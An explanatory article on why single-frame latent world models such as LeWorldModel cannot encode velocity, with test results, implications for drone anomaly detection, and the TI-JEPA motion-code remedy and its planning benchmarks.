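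The argument is short. If q is the arrangement of objects and q̇ their velocity, the image is some function of q alone. The latent is a function of the image, so it also depends on q alone:

z = h(q)

The encoder's input doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so two balls in the same place but moving in opposite directions have exactly the same latent. A model that receives only this latent and the action can at best predict the average of the possible outcomes. A larger encoder wouldn't help, because it would receive the same input.

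The team tested LeWorldModel's published weights on images from four tasks. Linear models could recover positions from the latents with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but could not recover velocities from one, two or three frames. In one task, PushT, heavy damping stops objects almost at once, so there is little velocity to recover. The team therefore reduced the damping and started pairs of runs from identical images with opposite velocities. The real runs moved more than 230 pixels apart in six seconds, but the model's predictions separated by less than 1% as much.

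This blind spot is complete only for a model that receives a single frame. LeWorldModel's predictor can use three frames. In the team's own experiments, three-frame models distinguished opposite velocities well on a rolling ball and a pendulum, but poorly on a cart-pole. The proof also does not apply to recurrent state-space models such as Dreamer's, whose state includes a summary of earlier frames.

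An anomaly detector can't identify an unusual speed by comparing single-frame latents with nominal ones. A drone falling towards the pad at twice its normal speed passes through the same views as a drone landing safely. A prediction from several frames and the executed actions could reveal the difference, if the model has learned to use these inputs.

The team's remedy, TI-JEPA, adds a motion code to the latent. It computes this code from the differences between the latents of the last three frames and trains the model to predict both position and motion. If the frames are identical, the code is exactly zero, so it might also help reveal a frozen camera on a moving drone.

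Zhang and colleagues tested TI-JEPA on images, but for planning, not anomaly detection. When the task was to reach a goal and stop, it finished closer to the goal than a single-frame model did, by 23% for the ball, 55% for the pendulum and 64% for the cart-pole. On images of a simulated robot arm, reversing the velocity changed TI-JEPA's predictions far more than those of a three-frame model. But its predicted paths separated about twice as far as the real ones, and it identified the direction of motion only 52.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. A detector using that model would respond to changes in motion but could not reliably identify which motion was normal.
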